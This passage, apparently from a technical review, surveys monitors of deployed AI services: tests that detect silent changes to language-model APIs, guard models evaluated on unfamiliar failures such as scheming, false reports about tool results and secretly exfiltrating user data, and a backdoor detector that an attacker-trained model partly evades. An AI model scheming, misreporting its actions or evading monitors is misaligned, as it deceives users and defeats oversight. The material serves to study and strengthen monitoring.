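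In the laboratory, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. It did much worse on the mildest alteration, storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected further training more than half the time, even when the new training data were computer code and the test prompts still came from Wikipedia. Prompts from one data domain can thus detect an alteration made for another, so detecting changes depends less on the choice of domain than the other monitoring jobs do.

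Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of replies needed per prompt to one by doing more of the work on their own computer. Their test requires a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with published weights. For each prompt, the monitor collects one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. It scores a reply by looking up how high each of its tokens stands in the local model's list of likely next tokens, and averaging the logarithms of these ranks. It then calculates

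r = share of local replies with a lower score than the service's reply

with ties broken at random. If both models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of 100 prompts should give a value below 0.1, another ten a value between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures the departure from this even spread. A check with 100 prompts takes 100 paid replies and 10,000 local ones.

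Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on models quantised to 4 bits, using 100 replies from the service for each test. They varied the quantised model's share of requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rates.

| Quantised model | Test | Chat prompts | Code prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | rank-based | 39% | 14% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Model Equality Testing | 21% | 17% | 24% |
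| Llama 3.2 3B | rank-based | 64% | 59% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Model Equality Testing | 63% | 35% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | rank-based | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | Model Equality Testing | 50% | 33% | 22% |

The rank-based test was better in eight of the nine comparisons, but its detection rate for Gemma was almost two thirds lower on code than on chat. The change was hardest to detect on code for Gemma and on maths for Mistral. With 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests detected the change only 4% to 9% of the time on every subject, close to the 5% false-alarm rate.

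### Watching a single token

Comparing whole replies every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues avoid most of the cost with log-probability tracking, which requires grey-box access. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the service returns for the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers vary a little even when the model stays the same, because a server processes each request together with other users' requests, and successive requests may go to different machines. The monitor therefore averages each token's value over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

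S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. As in Model Equality Testing, shuffling the measurements between the periods shows how large S would be by chance.

To compare methods, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of small alterations to open-weight language models. It took five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each by further training, removing weights or adding random noise, with each type of change applied at several strengths. The weakest training alteration is a single step on one example. The comparison also included a simple alternative that measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

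| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | 86–96% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | 80–94% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | 61–73% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking was clearly better than Model Equality Testing. Its confidence interval overlaps with the one for the algebra questions, so its main proven advantage over them is lower cost. The price covers one reply to each prompt per hour, while each comparison in the experiment used ten replies from each model.

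The averages also depend on how strong the alterations are. Model Equality Testing reached an AUROC of 90% only when half of a model's weights were missing, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and a thousandth or less for log-probability tracking. The three methods' scores would have been much closer on a benchmark with only large alterations. All three had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes a model through a small set of added weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

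### Border inputs

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a later method from Chauvin and colleagues, applies the boundary idea to language models and needs only the text of the reply. It relies on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The model divides its logits by the temperature T before applying the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

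At a low temperature, even a tiny difference in logits has a large effect on token probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, and a change to the model raises one token's logit by 0.01. The table shows how that token's probability changes.

| Temperature | The two tokens were tied | The token was already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | practically 100% before and after |
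| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | practically 100% before and after |

The B3IT theorem generalises this example. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit, and let SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measure how far a small alteration moves the output probabilities compared with the randomness of sampling. As T approaches zero,

if k = 1, SNR → 0

if k ≥ 2, SNR → ∞

Near temperature zero, a small change is therefore almost undetectable when one token is the most likely, but highly detectable when two tokens tie for most likely. The result for ties holds for almost every change, except those that leave the tied tokens exactly equally likely.

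In theory, exact ties between logits should almost never occur, since a logit can be any number. In practice, computers round the logits, and the calculation varies slightly between requests, so many models have prompts that get more than one answer even at temperature zero. The paper calls these prompts border inputs. The method has three steps.

1. Send many one-token prompts to the endpoint, three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that get different answers.
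2. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each answer comes up.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the record.

If a border input has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, so three matching answers on one input are weak evidence that the model has changed. An unchanged model would give three matching answers on each of five such inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

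On the TinyChange benchmark, with nine models and a wider range of alterations, B3IT reached an AUROC of 90% at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 61% at a similar cost and 88% at $67 a year. B3IT thus came close to log-probability tracking without using any probabilities. However, the benchmark's models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and providers don't release altered versions of their large commercial models that could be used to repeat the test.

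### Checks on live services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Testing an endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The team tested 15 endpoints with smaller models on three sets of prompts. Passages from Wikipedia exposed differences at three endpoints, coding tasks at five and chat instructions at five. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B differed only on code, and Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B differed only on chat.

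Gao and colleagues suggest that code and chat may be more sensitive to changes such as quantisation because they demand more knowledge. But the code and chat replies could also be five times as long as the continuations of Wikipedia passages, which gave the test more text to compare. In later experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where all replies had the same maximum length, code was worse than chat at revealing 4-bit quantisation in all three models. An auditor would do best to use prompts from the tasks that matter to the customer.

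Little outside evidence exists on whether these verdicts were right. Two companies had disclosed practices that alter the output. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and one of its endpoints failed. Together AI used quantisation, and all its endpoints passed, so either those endpoints didn't use it or the test missed it. (One of the authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.)

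A test may also correctly detect a trivial change. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the team restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the model in 21% of trials.

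*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three resellers of commercial models and found, for example, that one reseller's GPT-5 gave different answers from the official service on mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

Chauvin and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers. The study lasted more than four months in 2025, but they followed the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks. They compared each day's measurements with the previous day's and counted a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine across 14 endpoints, and OpenAI had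 none across 19. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. The team wrote to four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Because the threshold was strict, chance fluctuations are unlikely to explain most of the 37, but the study doesn't report a measured false-alarm rate or how many changes it missed. In at least one case, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text.

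In one of the B3IT study's two sets of live results, Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). The endpoints tested were mostly cheap because the team excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The team couldn't see the first token from two models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer.

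The monitoring used an earlier selection of 93 endpoints. The team found border inputs on 53 and checked those once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if an endpoint's answers stayed close to the record for at least four days and then clearly differed from it for at least four more, so they would have missed a brief fault. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. Two more changes occurred at other providers of a DeepSeek model, at about the time Together AI replaced that model with a newer version. Those providers may have done the same, but the team had no direct evidence of this.

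Eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies differed in their endpoints, dates and rules for counting a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that B3IT is more sensitive.

### From images to text

The boundary principle works for text as well as images. Le Merrer and Trédan's altered digits and B3IT's one-token prompts both work because a very small change in the model can flip a nearly tied answer. Few real users would send either kind of input, so such a monitor needs little or no data from the customer's own domain.

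To find such inputs, Wang and colleagues could vary an image continuously until it approached a boundary, while B3IT tries random tokens and keeps those that lie on one. On most of the services where B3IT found border inputs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests and cost less than a cent. Border inputs are also specific to a model. The odds that a prompt was a border input were 2.4 times as high as for other prompts if it was one for the same model at a different provider, but only 1.07 times as high if it was one for a different model. The monitor may therefore have to search again after a confirmed change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints.

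The other main difference is that language models sample their replies at random, so detecting a change takes repeated queries and a threshold. An image classifier that always returns the same label needs only one query per image and raises no false alarms. The cost of querying a language model also depends on the length of the reply, which is why the cheapest methods ask for only one token. Providers can limit this saving. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Checking only the first token can also miss some changes, such as a setting that shortens replies without affecting how they begin.

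There is no comparable evidence for speech. Commercial speech services change over time, but none of these studies tested a speech recogniser. The boundary principle should apply to speech recognisers because they have near-ties between words, but someone would still have to show how to find suitable recordings and how many queries a check would take. Gao and colleagues left image-generating models to future work.

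Comparing a service with its own past requires its past behavior to have been stable. *KBF* (2026) points out that relay endpoints, which pass requests on to other services, often lack this stability because they frequently switch the services they use. A monitor there would do better to compare the relay endpoint with the official one. Most of the methods also assume that the host answers test queries in the same way as other queries.

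### Changed answers and worse answers

None of these alarms shows that the model has got worse at any task. In the 2019 experiments, quantising one digit classifier raised its accuracy from 98.49% to 98.51%. A hidden backdoor changed the labels that another classifier gave to about 45% of the random black-and-white images, but lowered its accuracy on real digits by less than 0.6 percentage points.

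How much two language models differ is only a rough guide to a loss of ability. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between versions of Llama accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on coding tasks (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of versions were far apart even though both got almost every task wrong, because they failed in different ways. The relation also varies between tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that its measures of deviation related differently to results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, than to results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. It adds that outside observation alone can't establish whether a deviation is a harmless engineering choice or a breach of what the provider advertised. The difference between changed behaviour and lost ability was also central to a dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers.

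To find out whether a change matters, customers have to test the model on the tasks they use it for. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that customers write down how the model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update until it passes. In a small trial with several versions of language models, tests aimed at specific risks revealed declines that did not show up in overall scores. Customers could run B3IT every hour for a few dollars a year and save these more expensive tests for when it raises an alarm. They should also run the tests occasionally without an alarm, since B3IT can miss changes.

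## Experiments on monitors of generated text and robot actions

Generated text has no fixed set of labels for a monitor to count or compare. Replies with almost no words in common can mean the same thing, while adding a "not" can reverse a reply's meaning. The monitor therefore has to interpret the text, usually with its own language model, which also makes mistakes. A robot outputs a long series of motor commands, which a monitor can measure directly, but whether they were correct depends on what the robot was supposed to do.

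### Guard models on unfamiliar failures

A guard model learns to recognise harm from labelled examples, so an operator needs to know whether it also recognises kinds of harm missing from those examples. This is hard to test on ready-made guard models because they have trained on vast safety datasets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one such model, Nemotron-Safety-8B, was 65% accurate on prompts from public datasets, which it may have trained on, but 24% accurate on new prompts.

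Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark is called Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD). For the training set of 85,164 conversations, they took users' prompts from an existing collection, had a language model write replies with different degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, which became the test sets:

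- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the assistant into giving a harmful reply
- false reports about tools, such as telling the user that a failed operation succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's private data to outsiders
- computer code with security holes
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans to do harm later
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users instead of telling them the truth
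- controlling replies, in which the assistant tries to direct the user's life

A language model searched samples of the training set for each failure. It usually reported matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. Such behaviour may still appear in the general text used to pretrain the guard models' base models, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training.

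The team set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of harmful conversations caught at that threshold by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
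| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

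The guard model caught 91% of familiar harm but only 31% of unfamiliar harm on average. It did well on controlling replies but missed nearly all the failures that involved tools or code. In the training data, every tool use succeeded and counted as safe, so the guard model seems to have learned that tool use is generally safe.

The other columns add out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which are perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. Both are computed with the monitor's own models, so the monitor is still black-box. For perplexity, the team trained a separate language model on the safe conversations and measured how improbable each new conversation was under it. For Mahalanobis distance, they measured how far the guard model's internal activations were from those for safe training conversations. The monitor needs the full transcript, but many services hide the assistant's reasoning or tool use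 from customers, which would make hidden tool use or scheming much harder to detect.

The team combined the scores as a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The weight λ was the largest that did not reduce detection of familiar harm, so the unfamiliar test sets did not influence the choice. With both OOD scores, the average over the seven unfamiliar sets rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, also include the familiar harm. Jailbreaks contributed the most to the gain, while failures involving tools and code remained almost undetected. Perplexity is poor at finding these failures because it is an average over all tokens, so five very surprising tokens in a conversation of 500 hardly change it. A sycophantic reply raises the average more because it contains unusual flattery throughout.

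The two OOD scores added an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for five of the six base models and 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model, whose training settings may have been unsuitable. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But an operator with heavy traffic and few harmful conversations may need a false-alarm rate below 1%, and at 0.5% the two scores added less than 2 points for Gemma 2 9B.

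Two alternatives did worse. Five guard models trained for the same job gave such similar scores that combining them did not improve results. The team also prompted general-purpose models to score each conversation against written principles. By the paper's average, this caught 18.2% of unsafe conversations with Gemma 2 9B and none with the other five base models. The Gemma model occasionally gave safe conversations very bad scores, so keeping false alarms to 1% required an extremely strict threshold.

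OOD scores also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's training data cut its false alarms to 7.6% without reducing its detection of harm. That is still far above the intended 1%, and someone has to check the first alarms to find out that they are harmless. The test included no other harmless change.

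More varied training data helped guard models detect some failures. For each failure, the team trained six guard models, each with one of the other failures added to its training data, and counted the conversations that at least one of them caught. They then trained a single guard model on all six additions. For the smallest Gemma model, detection of scheming rose from 36% with the six separate models to 70% with the single one, but detection of sycophancy fell from 50% to 43%. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard model trained on many kinds of harm will recognise a new kind.

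### Agreement between repeated answers

A harmless reply can still be wrong. A monitor can look for such errors by repeating the question, as it can with text classifiers and audio models. With free text, it has to compare the meanings of the replies instead of labels or letters, usually by using a separate model to judge whether one text follows from another. A common version of this method, called the degree matrix, has three steps.

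1. Collect K answers to the same question.
2. Give each pair of answers a similarity s between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the average similarity, counting each answer's similarity to itself as 1, and subtract it from 1:

uncertainty = 1 − (1/K²) Σ s_ij

Suppose three answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon". If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have 0.1, the similarities add up to 5.2 and the uncertainty is 1 − 5.2/9, or 0.42. If all three answers meant Paris, with a similarity of 0.9 for every pair, the uncertainty would be 0.07. The calculation needs only the text, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. As *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the answers then agree closely even though the model is confidently wrong.

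In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on question answering, translation and summarisation, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio. To calculate it, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 0 means the method is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it discards them in the ideal order. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three models.

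| Signal | Access | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (degree matrix) | black-box | 0.42–0.54 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Perplexity of the answer | grey-box | 0.53–0.63 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Perplexity combined with agreement | grey-box | 0.57–0.65 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.31–0.45 |

Agreement was better than chance for every model and task, but less than half as useful for summaries as for answers to questions. One likely reason is that an article has many good summaries, which is how Hofmann and colleagues explained the weakness of perplexity on summaries. Here the perplexity comes from the watched model's own token probabilities. The best results came from multiplying perplexity by the average disagreement between the chosen answer and the other samples.

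An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), ranked the signals differently when it tested two other models on the same collection of news summaries. Agreement-based methods did best, and most signals based on token probabilities were about as good as chance or worse. The choice of models may explain part of the reversal. An operator who used either benchmark to pick a signal for summaries could therefore pick the wrong one for a different model.

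The 2024 benchmark also reported results by output length. For answers of one or two characters, the probability of the whole answer had a rejection ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for agreement. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.63. Agreement was weak on multiple-choice questions, where the few possible answers leave little room for variation. In the black-box tests, asking the models to state their confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions but poorly on questions with free answers.

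Later work supports the general idea of using agreement but does not establish a best method. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence for the idea on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into database queries. On the same three kinds of task, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, showed that similarity-based methods can give better calibrated confidence than the alternatives they tested. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on four sets of questions with newer models, including GPT-5-mini. No method was best in all conditions, but combinations of several signals did well in most.

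### How answer length distorts the comparison

Researchers need to know which answers are right to test an uncertainty score, and for free text they often use an automatic measure to judge this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test becomes unfair if the score and the measure both depend on the length of the answer.

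Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". Because of the extra words, the reply scores only 0.29 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, and counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, because it is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of two tokens has a probability of 81% and one of eight tokens has 43%. An uncertainty score based on this probability therefore marks the long answer as doubtful, and the evaluation counts this as a detected error even though the answer is correct.

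Santilli and colleagues prove that random mistakes in measuring correctness only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 50%, whereas mistakes that depend on the same factor as the uncertainty score can change which method ranks first. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven measures of correctness, on four models and four sets of questions. Using answer length as the uncertainty score was competitive when correctness was measured by word overlap, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's judgements also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. However, if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its errors may again favour that score.

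This experiment covered only question answering. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that uncertainty scores also depend strongly on length in translation, mathematics and summarisation. Perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, so it makes long answers look more certain, whereas the probability of the whole answer makes them look less certain. Measures of translation quality hardly depend on length, so in translation the bias makes a monitor less accurate without making it look better than it is.

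The 2024 benchmark probably avoided most of this distortion, because it relied mainly on accuracy and on measures that use a language model, including AlignScore, which Santilli and colleagues found to be independent of length. For summaries, the benchmark also used ROUGE-L. One method looked far better than all others under ROUGE-L but lost its advantage under AlignScore.

### Asking a classifier for its evidence

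Language models that classify text can also explain their labels, so a monitor can check the explanations as well as the labels. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) used explanations to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training, so that any input containing a secret word or phrase, called the trigger, gets the label the attacker wants. A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary test data, and the customer doesn't know the trigger.

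Their method, Groundedness Drift, asks the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then checks whether the summary reflects the input:

drift = 1 − the larger of (word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity compares the summary with each clause of the input and takes the best match. If a hidden trigger makes the model label a hostile film review "positive", the summary may praise the film in words that don't appear in the review. The monitor sets a separate threshold for each label, using 256 ordinary inputs, and sends the 5% with the highest drift to a human.

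Liu and Zou planted four kinds of backdoor in two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters. Before monitoring, the attacks worked at least 98.7% of the time. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that still received the attacker's label and passed the monitor.

| Task | Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | SST-2 | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | 0–0.6% | 0% |
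| Type of question | TREC | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Jigsaw | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Topic of news stories | AG News | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The method worked across datasets with one clear exception. On AG News, half of the attacks that used a trigger designed to blend into the text got past the monitor on Qwen, but only 1% did on Mistral. The failure therefore depends on both the dataset and how the particular model writes its explanations. The actual false-alarm rate was never above 3.7%. Another method, which checks whether the classifier's reasoning supports its label, had an AUROC of only 25% to 79% on Qwen, so the useful signal was the link between the explanation and the input.

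An attacker who knows about the monitor can weaken it considerably. Liu and Zou trained Qwen to give the attacker's label on AG News together with an explanation that seemed to fit the story. The AUROC of Groundedness Drift fell to between 37% and 57%. They added checks, such as having the model classify its quoted evidence alone and the story without that evidence. This raised the AUROC to between 63% and 67%, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 46% to 63% of the attacks still succeeded. Liu and Zou recommend using the extra checks to choose what a human should review and advise against using them to block inputs automatically.

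### Robot actions

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether a robot's movements alone reveal its failures. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The monitor receives only these commands. It can count how often a joint reverses direction or how often the robot exceeds a speed limit, or measure jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes.

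Gupta ran three robot-control models in simulation. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy had to push an object into place on a flat surface, and ACT had to pass a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. Each model failed roughly 40% of its attempts. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, based on 100 attempts for each of the pushing models and 50 for ACT.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
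|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| Similarity of successive movements | 86% | 71% | 70% |
| Jerk | 88% | 69% | 41% |
| Breaking the speed limit | 69% | 52% | 41% |
| Standing still | 49% | 53% | 50% |

Frequent reversals predicted failure in all three models, presumably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making no progress. Speed predicted failure poorly, although Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in the software that runs such models. Gupta concludes that speed has no predictive value anywhere, which is slightly too strong, since 69% for VQ-BeT is better than guessing. For Diffusion Policy, exceeding the speed limit was, if anything, associated with success, because successful attempts involved larger movements. A speed limit may still prevent damage, but staying within it doesn't show that the robot is succeeding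 at its task.

The results for jerk probably reflect how the models produce movements. VQ-BeT chooses from a fixed set of actions and jumps between them, so its failures are jerky. Diffusion Policy refines each movement gradually, so its motion stays smooth even when it fails. These two models had the same task and starting conditions, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. ACT had a different robot and task, so its intermediate result could be due to either.

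Gupta calculated these signals over whole attempts, so the AUROCs don't show how early a monitor could stop a failing robot. The experiments also didn't include physical robots or larger models such as OpenVLA. No monitor of this kind can detect every failure, because a robot can move smoothly and confidently towards the wrong object. To detect that, the monitor also needs the instruction and the camera images.

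Monitors with access to the robot model's internals may generalise better across tasks. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that a model's internal features move into the same region when it fails at different tasks. Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used internal layers to detect up to 30% more failures early than the best trained alternative at the same false-alarm rate. A customer can't use either method on a model that runs on someone else's server. Changing the robot model remains a problem in any case, since the same detectors in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) caught very different shares of different models' failures.

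### Signals that carried over and settings that did not

Reversals of direction and agreement between answers generalised best, since both gave a signal in the correct direction for every model and kind of task in the main comparisons. Groundedness Drift also worked across text datasets, as long as the attacker had not prepared for it. Jerk worked for one robot model but failed for another on the same task. Guard models detected some new kinds of harm but missed others almost completely.

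Even the signals that carried over needed new thresholds. Average jerk was 21.6 for VQ-BeT, 8.0 for Diffusion Policy and 0.054 for ACT, so an alarm level set for one would not work for another. Liu and Zou set new thresholds for each classifier, and Feng and colleagues had to add Swahili examples to a detector whose threshold had suited English. Operators can make these adjustments with examples of normal behaviour, which are easy to collect, but they need examples of a new robot's failures to find out whether jerk or reversals is the better signal for it.

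## Observation of commercial speech, text and image services

On live language-model endpoints, researchers can often detect a change but can't tell whether it made the answers worse. Two Stanford University studies avoided this problem by sending the same labelled examples to commercial services at different dates between 2020 and 2022. The examples and their correct answers stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the service. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, compared speech, text and image services over a year, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, added more tasks and another year. (HAPI stands for "History of APIs", and an API is the interface through which a customer's software queries a service.) *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019) had earlier examined whether computer vision services stay consistent as they evolve. These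 services predate current models, so the results don't show how accurate or stable such services are today.

### Thirty-six pairs of service and dataset

Chen, Cai and colleagues chose three tasks: recognising spoken commands, judging whether a review is positive or negative, and naming the emotion on a face. For each task, they sent four public datasets to three services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of the 36 pairs of service and dataset.

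| Task | Pairs that changed | Rate | Services with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 6 of 12 | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 4 of 12 | 33% | 1 of 3 |
| Facial emotion | 2 of 12 | 17% | 2 of 3 |

A study of one task alone would therefore have reported a rate of 50%, 33% or 17%. *Machine Learning API Shift Assessments* (2021), an early workshop version of the same work, covered only sentiment and reported changes in about 33% of its 12 pairs. That happens to equal the rate for all three tasks together, but a paper covering only speech or only faces would have reported a rate well above or below it.

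The ranking of the tasks also depends on whether changes are counted by service-dataset pair or by service. All four sentiment changes came from Amazon, while Google's and Baidu's sentiment services stayed within 1% on every dataset. Counted by service, facial emotion changed more often than sentiment. Amazon's four changes may all reflect one update, so the 12 sentiment pairs provide less evidence than 12 independent results would. Even if the results were independent, a gap as wide as the one between speech and faces would arise by chance about 19% of the time. The study is weak evidence that speech services generally change more often than face services.

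Results also differed between datasets for the same task. All three speech services changed on DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, but none changed on FLUENT, which contains phrases such as "turn on the light".

Most changes were between 1% and 3%, but a few were much larger. IBM's accuracy on AudioMNIST, a bigger collection of spoken digits, fell by 7 points, partly because the service began to transcribe "four" as "five". Google's accuracy on DIGIT rose by 24 points, mostly on recordings that the service had previously treated as empty. A small overall change could also hide larger ones that offset each other. Amazon's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell by only 1.1 points, but the service began to misclassify positive reviews that made up about 5% of the dataset and to correctly classify negative reviews that made up about 4%.

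### The MASA algorithm

To find such shifts between classes, a customer has to compare the service's confusion matrices from two dates. This takes many queries, each of which costs money. Chen, Cai and colleagues designed a sampling algorithm, MASA, to reduce the number of queries. If a service almost always recognises "one" but often confuses "four" with "five", a recording of "four" is a more informative query than a recording of "one".

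The customer needs a labelled dataset and the earlier confusion matrix. MASA then works as follows.

1. Sort the examples into groups by their correct label and their difficulty. A cheap open-source model can supply the difficulty levels through its confidence scores, and three levels are enough in practice.
2. Send two random examples from each group to the service.
3. Estimate each group's uncertainty, σ, from how much the service's answers vary within it.
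4. Send another example from the group with the highest priority, and update that group's figures.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Weight each group's results by its share of the dataset, add them up into a new confusion matrix, and subtract the old one.

The uncertainty and the priority are

σ² = 1 − Σ (share of the group's answers with label j)²

priority = (p / n) × (σ + (a / n)^¼)

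Here p is the group's share of the dataset, n is the number of queries already sent from that group, and a is a constant, normally 1. The last term favours groups with few queries so far, because their estimated σ may be far off.

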